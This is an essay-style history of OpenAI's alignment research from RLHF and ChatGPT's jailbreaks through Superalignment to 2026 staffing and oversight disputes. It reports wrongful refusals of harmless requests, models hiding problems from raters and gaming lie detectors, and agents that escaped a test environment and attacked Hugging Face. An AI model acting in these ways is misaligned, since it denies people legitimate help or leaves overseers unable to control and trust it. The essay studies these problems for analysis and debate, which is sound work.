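These figures hold only if users resemble the testers and each conversation is independent, and neither is true of people looking for a jailbreak. Someone who rewords a request 200 times has a 2 percent chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, so about 100 of 5,000 people this persistent would find one. This resembles WebGPT's best-of-*n* selection, except that the user, not a reward model, picks the answer. Once somebody publishes wording that works, other people can reuse it, and the original failure rate no longer predicts how often failures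 will occur.

This is a good argument for testing on a large scale, but it does not mean OpenAI had to open ChatGPT to everyone at once. About 30,000 test conversations would have given it a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. A trial with a limited number of outside users could have produced that many conversations in days. It would still have missed much of what the public found, because it would have involved fewer people with less varied ideas.

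### Out of control, or doing what the user asked?

In December 2022 some commentators took the jailbreaks as proof that the world's leading AI companies could not control their AIs. They pointed out that OpenAI badly wanted ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, had skilled people working on it, and used the best method it had, yet members of the public with no special access still got the model to comply. The argument applied even if the answers, such as offensive jokes, did little harm. Redwood Research had run into the same problem on a smaller scale when it trained a story-writing model to avoid violence and found that clever prompts could still elicit it.

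These critics expected OpenAI to fix most of the failures that users reported, but doubted that this would be enough for later systems. If the company started with 100 failures in a million conversations and halved the rate with each round of training, it would see fewer than one in a million after seven rounds. That would be excellent for a chatbot that writes wedding speeches, but a system that runs a power grid and makes a billion decisions would still fail almost 800 times. Repairing failures one at a time would also not work on a model that behaved well during training and differently later.

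MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* makes a similar case about future systems. It relies partly on a 2023 statement in which Sutskever and Leike, OpenAI's alignment lead, wrote that OpenAI had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. That statement supports MIRI's main premise, at least for systems much smarter than people.

Other people thought the critics had misread the evidence. They argued that in a jailbreak, a person decides what they want and the model provides it, and that ChatGPT did not look for ways around its own training or pursue a plan unprompted. They classed jailbreaks as misuse, which calls for measures against harmful users, or as a robustness problem. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose went further in 2023 and argued that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. Their essay drew long responses, including *Thoughts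 on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023).

Pope and Belrose are right that a jailbroken model responds to human direction, but that direction comes from the user, and OpenAI had wanted the model to refuse. Whether a jailbreak counts as a failure of alignment therefore depends on whose intentions the model should follow. Ouyang and colleagues had trained InstructGPT to follow its users' intentions, and by that standard a model that helps a shoplifter is aligned. The Codex paper defines a system as misaligned when it can do what people want but does not. If those people are the developers, a jailbroken ChatGPT was misaligned, because it could evidently refuse, having refused the same request when it was worded differently.

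Christiano took the developers' side of this question. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, his post from December 2022, defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. One of his examples of misalignment was that AI systems of the time would often say offensive things or help users break the law, against the wishes of the company that designed them. So he counted jailbreaks as alignment failures, although he also thought those systems could not take over the world.

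Christiano wanted to keep alignment separate from each company's policy on content. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction, at around 10 to 20 percent. He worried that if companies presented extremely inoffensive chatbots as the great success of alignment, people annoyed by the chatbots would turn against alignment research as a whole. One reader suggested that OpenAI state prominently on the chat page that ChatGPT was aligned to the company's chosen raters, so that users could direct their anger at OpenAI instead of at the idea of steering a model.

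Stephen Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, accepted Christiano's point about backlash but thought researchers should emphasize what today's failures can teach them. For example, a self-driving car needs methods for noticing unfamiliar situations and handling them safely, and more dangerous systems will need such methods too. Casper also saw a much greater threat to alignment's reputation in how often people worried about extinction ignored nearer problems. His argument about learning from today's failures applies well to the jailbreaks, because a company that learns to make a refusal hold against thousands of determined users, whether or not it calls this alignment work, can use what it learned later.

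*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a more recent essay, gives the most pessimistic interpretation, treating jailbreaks as evidence of a failure of inner alignment. It argues against people, including Leike, who are hopeful because language models already reason well about morality. Jailbreaks weaken that hope, since a model that can explain why a request is wrong may still carry it out. But they are much weaker evidence that the model has a different objective. A model that had only learned to refuse requests resembling those in its training would fail in the same way when a request looked unfamiliar, without having a different objective.

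### Failures without a hostile user

The faults that OpenAI had admitted at launch help to decide between these interpretations, because misuse cannot explain the many that occurred when well-meaning users asked ordinary questions.

Wrongful refusals are one example. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to answer harmless questions, but it sometimes declined them. Some of these refusals follow from arithmetic. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is harmful, and a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. For 10,000 requests, the results for this model and a stricter version are as follows.

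| | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 198 |
| Stricter model: refuses 99% and 5% | 99 | 495 |

Two-thirds of the original model's refusals are mistakes. The stricter model prevents four more harmful answers but wrongly refuses almost 300 more people. A company can reduce both kinds of error only by making the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

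The critics were right that this, too, is a failure of control, because the model did not do what its developer wanted. But refusing some innocent requests while granting some dangerous ones is what one would expect from a model that has learned a rough boundary between the two and often misclassifies requests. It does not support the theory of a hidden objective, because a model with a hidden objective of causing harm would have no reason to refuse a harmless question.

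Confident errors are even harder to call misuse, since they harm the user. Robustness explains only part of the problem. When ChatGPT claimed not to know an answer and then gave it after a slight rewording, this was much the same instability as when a rewording defeated a refusal. It had the ability and did not use it, which the Codex paper would call misalignment. But when a model invents the birthplace of a poet it has never read about, no wording will produce the right answer. That error comes partly from a lack of knowledge and partly from training that rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance.

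The argument that companies find and fix such faults by releasing their models is also weaker for false answers. People post striking jailbreak answers online, and users notice when the model refuses them, but a user who believes a false answer doesn't know there is anything to report. A million conversations may contain thousands of confident errors that users never report, or that they rate with a thumbs-up.

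The public test of December 2022 showed that training on human comparisons (RLHF) had made ChatGPT much more likely to respond as OpenAI wished, including to plain requests for offensive material, but that OpenAI still could not guarantee any response. The test showed little about whether a more capable model would pursue goals of its own, because ChatGPT's failures have simpler explanations.

Commenters on Christiano's post were already discussing who would gain from better control of AI. Christiano expected developers to offer AIs with different rules for customers to choose from. One reader doubted this would happen if training became so expensive that only a few companies could afford it. The reader thought those companies might all give their models the same outlook, even without agreeing to, and would then have great cultural influence. Christiano replied that a company that put its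 own preferences ahead of its customers' would become a political target, and that people who disliked such uses of AI should oppose them directly instead of hoping that nobody could control AI. Better control by OpenAI would have given users in 2022 fewer mistaken refusals, but also fewer ways around rules they disagreed with.

### Refusals after 2022

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content the company did not allow. In the earlier example, this would reduce 100 failures in a million conversations to 18. The figure is a relative change on OpenAI's own tests, so it does not show how often GPT-4 still complied. The rate could have fallen from 50 percent to 9, or from 1 percent to 0.18. The figure also does not measure how well the model resisted people who kept rewording their requests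 to get around its refusals.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for a large group of governments, found that it had become harder to get harmful outputs from AI systems, but that users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request. Critics in 2022 had predicted roughly this for ordinary products. The finding also bears out those who had expected companies to learn from the failures that release exposed.

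Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment depends on context and people's preferences, but that some limits on a model's behavior should hold even when a user is actively trying to break them. They treat enforcing these limits as a separate problem, which they call capability control, and sort the methods for it by stage of a model's lifecycle, starting with its training data. A model that has never learned something dangerous cannot reveal it, however a user words the request.

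Filtering the data also has drawbacks. In one case from the same weeks as ChatGPT's launch, Stability AI delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it on pictures without sexual content. According to a reader of *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, the new version seemed worse at drawing people, presumably because the filter had removed a large share of the pictures of people. Some users were annoyed enough to start training their own models, and the reader knew of at least one person who had bought a machine with four high-end graphics chips to do it.

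## Whether the team's work reduced risk or sped up development

Training with human feedback made language models easier to control and easier to sell. Some people who worried about AI risk thought the second effect outweighed the first. They believed OpenAI's alignment team had removed an obstacle to commercial AI, and that the resulting money and competition would leave less time to solve the harder alignment problems. The team's defenders thought others would soon have done the same work, and that researchers needed it before they could make progress on those problems.

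### The case that it sped up development

The critics' main example was ChatGPT. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one of them argued in early 2023 that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, the critic raised the $10 billion estimate by half.

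Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly for other reasons: it talked directly to ordinary users, it was easy to try, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. Three months before ChatGPT, Hilton had written in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that GPT-3 and the API had already created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around large language models. Even the critic guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

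Still, a company can hardly sell a chatbot that insults its customers. Microsoft released one called Tay in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Some critics argue that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, investors and governments would have paid it little attention. They compare alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Those systems help make a nuclear arsenal possible, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

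People outside the alignment forums had a similar complaint. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argued that alignment researchers were solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for" rather than the problem of human extinction.

Other critics thought RLHF made alignment itself harder. A commenter on Hilton's post argued that RLHF favors any behavior that hides problems from the people judging the model, even if it hides them by accident. Another reader defended RLHF by arguing that people are bad at writing down exactly what they want, so a reward learned from their judgments should be less wrong than a handwritten one. This reader thought developers could therefore optimize the learned reward harder before anything went badly wrong. The critic called this reasonable but replied that a bad handwritten reward would probably cause obvious failures while models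 were still weak, and that RLHF makes such early warnings less likely.

A thought experiment from the discussion of Christiano's post illustrates how training can make a warning sign less reliable. Suppose developers reward a model for passing a lie detector that reads its internal activity, then train a second model to copy the first one's answers exactly. A commenter expected the first model to look more honest on the detector, despite the identical answers, because it had been rewarded for passing. Developers could then trust the detector less on the first model than on the second.

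### The charge of safetywashing

Hilton's post also drew the charge of safetywashing, which means using safety work to make a company look more responsible than it is. One commenter rewrote the post as a defense of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, with research on smoke-free products in place of alignment research. Hilton replied that rhetoric like this would discourage OpenAI's employees from talking to the alignment community.

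Another reader thought the comparison went too far, because Philip Morris was probably more deliberate about deceiving people, but found that Hilton's post had much the same effect as safetywashing. This reader thought the post corrected several misconceptions that almost nobody held. Hilton had shown, for example, that OpenAI was aware of the dangers of a race to build AGI, but the critics' complaint was that the company knew about them and made them worse. The reader described OpenAI as having a very productive department for creating the risk and a smaller one for reducing it.

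The commenter who thought RLHF hid problems also accused the people behind it of paying "lip service" to alignment. Christiano objected that many machine learning researchers considered the critics' work useless too, and that it would be more accurate to say the two sides disagreed about what would help. The commenter then proposed to test the researchers' commitment by asking whether they had ever considered if a project would raise or lower the chance of extinction, and whether the answer could have stopped the project.

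Christiano had talked with the WebGPT researchers early on, while they were wondering about this question. He had thought the risk was very small, and he believed that convincing arguments otherwise would probably have stopped the project. The critic accepted that Christiano's account disproved the claim and corrected the original comment. The account covers only one project, but it is direct evidence that some of these researchers took the question seriously.

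The researchers' sincerity does not settle the charge, however, because a company can use their work to improve its image while giving that work little weight in decisions. How OpenAI's leaders treated the alignment team is better evidence. In 2022 Hilton wrote that the company's alignment work was "much more than just a token effort". In May 2024 he withdrew the opinion of OpenAI's leadership that included this statement.

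Leike resigned from OpenAI the same month. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI: Exodus*, Leike also said that the team he led by then lacked resources, that OpenAI had broken a public promise to give it computing power, and that the company was neglecting the safety needs of its next generation of models. Altman acknowledged that much work remained.

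*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a forum response to the 2022 plan, had warned that product incentives would lead companies to use powerful research tools to speed up everything, not just alignment. Leike's statement supports this general worry about incentives, and he was well placed to judge because he had led alignment research at OpenAI since about early 2021. The statement is weaker evidence about 2021 and 2022, since he did not say when the problem began and his most specific complaints concern later years. He was also criticizing the company's priorities, not RLHF.

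### Christiano's defense

Christiano's retrospective, published in January 2023, covers his work from 2017 to 2020, but most of its arguments apply equally to the team that Leike took over. He thought researchers should try the basic solution to a problem before working on its more speculative difficulties. He believed few people would take seriously an argument about how RLHF might fail if nobody had built it, especially while existing models misbehaved in much simpler ways.

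Later proposals also depended on RLHF. Debate and recursive reward modeling both train a model on expensive judgments, and Christiano's team could not have implemented either before RLHF worked. He thought practical experience would also help settle a disagreement with Yudkowsky, who often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Some of these plans were little more than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and Christiano believed engineers could build them in small steps.

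He also answered the objection that RLHF hides problems. Researchers can still train models without it. They can also let a weak judge train a model and have a stronger judge check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseer. Such examples are hard to study in any other way. Gao and colleagues had used a similar design to study overoptimization.

Ouyang and colleagues argued in the InstructGPT paper that companies are more likely to adopt an alignment method if it costs them little. Companies did adopt RLHF, but mainly because it improved their products, and the critics objected to that improvement. The low cost is therefore an advantage only if widespread use of RLHF reduces risk.

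Christiano also doubted that making AI less useful was a good way to slow it down. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and voters would resist new ones. If language models stayed awkward to use, people would underestimate them for longer, and progress would be more sudden once they noticed. He preferred that training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a company already spending heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

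A former employee argued under Hilton's post that building AI earlier, when computing power was more expensive, would slow later progress, and that this benefit probably outweighed the loss of a few years of early safety research. But they thought other drawbacks were larger still, such as the safety community having less time to grow. Hilton was very unsure whether slowing OpenAI's capabilities work would have been better, but he would have slowed it if he had to choose.

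Arguments like these are convenient for anyone who wants to build AI quickly. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that they should therefore meet a higher standard. Companies have far stronger incentives to advance capabilities than alignment, and the few alignment researchers have little time to look for flaws in each new justification. Christiano defended some work on RLHF, but wrote that improving it is not automatically alignment research and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

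### How much sooner did ChatGPT arrive?

One commenter argued to Christiano that his work either made no difference, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefits.

The same reasoning applies to the harm. Suppose the work brought the method forward by $T$ months, and that each month of having it earlier produced a benefit $b$ for alignment and a harm $h$ from faster development. The net effect is

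$$T\,(b - h).$$

If RLHF would have come anyway, $T$ is small, which reduces both the harm and the benefit. According to the critic who made the $10 billion estimate, people who had defended RLHF in earlier conversations thought the work might well not happen without them, and argued instead that it was not removing a commercial bottleneck. The formula assumes that the benefit and the harm arrived together, but OpenAI could have published its research on human feedback without releasing a free chatbot.

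Other groups were close behind in some respects. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design all these models are based on, and Alec Radford at OpenAI, for reasons unrelated to alignment, had introduced the pretraining method behind GPT-3. Google had trained a model on the FLAN collection of instructions by 2021, and by early 2022 it had LaMDA, a conversational model trained without RLHF. Six months before WebGPT, Facebook's AI laboratory published work on a language model with access to a search engine.

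Evidence about RLHF itself is less independent. Anthropic published its own RLHF assistant in April 2022, and DeepMind followed in September with Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. But former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, Christiano's former colleague, helped build Sparrow. The critic pointed out that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF without such connections in the more than two years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

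Christiano replied that John Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. He believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and said that Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if convinced that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

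They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT had needed RLHF. Christiano thought supervised learning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He cited comparisons that had found real but modest differences between text-davinci-003 and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, which was trained without PPO. One user remembered ChatGPT being much better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, but others pointed out that the newer models might also have been trained on different data.

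Text-davinci-002 had also learned from labelers' ratings, so this comparison supports the defense less than it appears to. A small difference between the two models suggests that reinforcement learning added little, but it doesn't show that the alignment team's work as a whole added little.

Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, is weak evidence that supervised learning was a poor substitute for RLHF. The critic raised the case in February 2023, after another forum member guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Sydney had behaved so erratically that the critic considered it commercially unviable, but this behavior had other possible causes. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that LaMDA and text-davinci-002 did not. Sydney also read web pages, which users were deliberately filling with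 text to provoke it.

A popular chatbot would probably have appeared without OpenAI's alignment team, since several companies had capable models and were already training them to converse or follow instructions. The delay seems more likely to have been months than many years. Nobody can measure the delay, because the laboratories that used RLHF had learned it from much the same people.

### Weeks, rivals and wasted time

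Christiano and the critic tried to work out what ChatGPT's release meant for the arrival of AGI. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an additional $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano had thought the figure far too high, but on so broad a definition of investment he was willing to accept it. He had also complained that the critic's method would assign effects to GPT-3, ChatGPT and other causes that added up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later noted that this was partly wrong, because for independent causes it is the variances that add up, not the effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 causes that each shift it by $10 billion:

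$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100.$$

Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that much of the new money would go directly toward AGI. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AGI's arrival by a few days. These are all guesses by people with a stake in the argument, but the two sides' estimates differed by only weeks.

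Speeding up AI development by a few weeks may matter less than which companies joined the race. The critic worried most that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and that their commitment to AI would make it harder to regulate. Another commenter thought regulation could become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors and startling new products might increase public support for it.

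The argument against his work that Christiano found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with better models. On this argument, researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited smaller models. Christiano had expected debate and the splitting of tasks to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100. The book summaries fit this account, since feedback on the higher-level summaries had brought no measurable improvement. The head start therefore helped less than he had hoped, though it gave researchers early practice with these methods.

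More recent reassessments have been less favorable to OpenAI and to this kind of alignment work. In March 2026 Hilton added that many claims in his 2022 post were no longer true of OpenAI, and that he no longer held many of the opinions in it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, questions alignment as a goal. He argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give people, even if it never escaped human control. A well-aligned system might refuse to design a virus for a doomsday cult, but other developers could use the same training techniques to build one that would agree. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could make an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

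Nielsen therefore thinks that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. If he is right, RLHF's benefit is smaller than Christiano believed, because controlling one company's models does not protect anyone from another company's models. But his argument concerns systems far beyond ChatGPT, and he accepts that societies have usually managed new technologies by dealing with problems as they arose. The older reason for alignment research also still applies, since a superintelligent system that nobody could control would be dangerous whoever built it.

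## From the alignment team to Superalignment

The alignment team's practical alignment group had worked mainly on GPT-4, but once ChatGPT became a major product, improving ChatGPT's training was too big a job for a small research team. In the July 2023 podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Filan that this work had moved to many other teams and probably occupied more than a hundred people. The alignment team's other group, scalable alignment, became the basis of the new Superalignment team.

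OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike now shared the leadership with Ilya Sutskever, who made the subject his main research focus. Researchers from the alignment team and elsewhere in the company joined the new team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) cites a tweet by Leike saying that most of the alignment team had joined. The new team started with about 20 people. Leike expected it to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely ever to exceed a hundred.

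OpenAI gave the team four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work.

### What Superalignment kept from the 2022 plan

Superalignment kept the central idea of the August 2022 plan, an AI system that does alignment research, as well as the use of models to help people evaluate difficult work.

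Leike wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research. If people have to do only a fraction $1-f$ of the work themselves, the same number of people can produce

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as much research. Automating 99 percent would multiply output by 100, and 99.9 percent by 1,000. This assumes that the automated part takes no human time at all, so if checking a model's work took even 5 percent of the original effort, output could grow at most twentyfold. The plan therefore still depended on people being able to evaluate research much faster than they could produce it.

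The main additions were ways to check whether the automated researcher was aligned. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside the model. Unlike the 2022 plan, the new one therefore included a step that relied on interpretability, though early results were modest. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in GPT-2 do, and Leike said the explanations were generally not very good.

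OpenAI also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its methods could detect them. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by trying to get inside and shake your hand. For example, a model might secretly try to get a person to say a certain catchphrase. This would show whether the model could deceive its overseers, without giving it practice at anything dangerous.

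Another addition was research on generalization, or how a model behaves on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Leike had originally wanted to avoid depending on generalization. If people check a random sample of everything a model does, the unchecked work is the same kind as the checked work, and the model will probably treat both alike. But some tasks may be too hard for people to check. A group led by Collin Burns therefore divided existing datasets into easy problems, which a small model could solve, and harder ones. It then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the whole set, so that good supervision on easy problems might carry over to hard ones.

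The deadline was new as well. Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it within three. This schedule depended on progress elsewhere at OpenAI, because the team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it was not capable enough to be very useful. Leike said that if the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public.

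### The promise of computing power

The 20 percent applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which Leike said included chips it had ordered but not yet received. If the company later had four times as much computing power, the same amount would be 5 percent of the total. Leike still thought it was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and possibly larger than all the others combined.

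OpenAI did not explain how it would spread this computing power over four years. One person interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, the team would have had 20,000 of them for all four years in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

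Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made them. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to requests for comment.

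The promise ran until 2027 and applied to superintelligence alignment, not just to this team, so OpenAI could have argued in early 2024 that it still had time to keep it. If the sources are right, that defense would be weak, because a company that meant to provide the chips later had little reason to refuse small requests from a team so far below its share.

Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team still published one of its main results in December 2023, from experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

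Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, Leike because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI then disbanded Superalignment and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. The team had existed for ten months of its planned four years. In their response to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman emphasized rigorous testing and close links between safety and capabilities research. Kahn understood this to mean more testing of models in development and less work on methods for much more powerful ones. Developing such methods had been the purpose of scalable alignment since 2021.

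### Where the researchers went

Leike soon joined Anthropic, as The Decoder reported, and he still works there.

John Schulman, who had written the August 2022 plan with Leike and Jeff Wu, left for Anthropic in August 2024, the second of the three to do so. By then he was OpenAI's alignment lead, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. Jacob Hilton also left OpenAI and now directs the Alignment Research Center.

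Other safety staff also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August. He had resigned because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks. His estimate, like Hilton's in 2022, depends on whom he counted.

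### The Mission Alignment team

In September 2024, four months after Superalignment ended, OpenAI created a team called Mission Alignment. The similar name has caused confusion, and The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) calls the team Superalignment's successor. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, however, OpenAI created it to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Leike's teams had instead worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

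Joshua Achiam led the team. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", and in July he told colleagues that he was leaving after nine years.

### Alignment research at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI continued alignment research after 2024 but spread it over several teams. In July 2026 Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and the head of alignment, led this work. That month Mark Chen, the chief research officer, also put her in charge of the company's safety teams, according to *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired* (Wong, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese.

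Chen said the change would involve safety researchers earlier and more directly in decisions about models and products. Critics argued, according to The Next Web's summary, that a safety team inside the research organization has less power to delay or stop a product than one that reports separately. The alignment team's history supports both sides to some extent. InstructGPT reached customers because the people who built it worked closely with those who ran the product, but Superalignment could not get the chips it wanted from executives who also had to supply everyone else.

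In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy restructuring. A few weeks earlier, agents running on those models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios also listed several departures from the safety side, including that of Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams.

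That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams now handled these subjects, and they mainly disagreed about whether this still counted as a Preparedness team.

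OpenAI's researchers also publish informal updates on the company's *Alignment Research Blog*. A 2026 post describes LASER, a method for finding the data most worth examining when OpenAI evaluates a model's safety. LASER is closer to the old practical alignment work than to research on superintelligence.

### Christiano's return

Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, in September 2026, more than five years after he left OpenAI. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the non-profit and the company, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

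Christiano was also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. To limit the conflict of interest, he agreed not to take part in its evaluations of any company's models or in any of its other work concerning OpenAI.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He mainly feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and improve so quickly that people permanently lost control of them. He put the chance of such a loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and cautioned that these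 numbers were his personal judgment, not the result of a model.

The three-year figure alone is similar to the 10 to 20 percent he gave in late 2022 for the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI. One of his reasons concerns reinforcement learning, which he had helped bring to language models. Developers now train agents to maximize reward, and he thought recent incidents showed that the danger of such agents undermining human control was no longer only theoretical.

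### Dismissals and outside assessors

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had played a key part in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and had examined the attack from outside. He wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning, over several months, that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

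Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. If Korbak is right that OpenAI gave its reasons only verbally, outsiders have little evidence for checking either account. On 8 October the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had joined a month earlier, and said that their former colleagues were now afraid.

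Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It had not done so by 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the organizations that would assess its models from inside the company. They will independently evaluate how well the models are aligned and how well OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work.

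Leike had wanted something similar in 2023. He told Filan that Superalignment was poorly placed to audit OpenAI because it was part of the company, and that it is easy to convince yourself of something you have an incentive to believe. The new assessors are more independent than his team was, but they work on OpenAI's premises under rules that also cover disputes and publication. How useful they are as a check will depend largely on whether they can publish findings the company would rather keep private.
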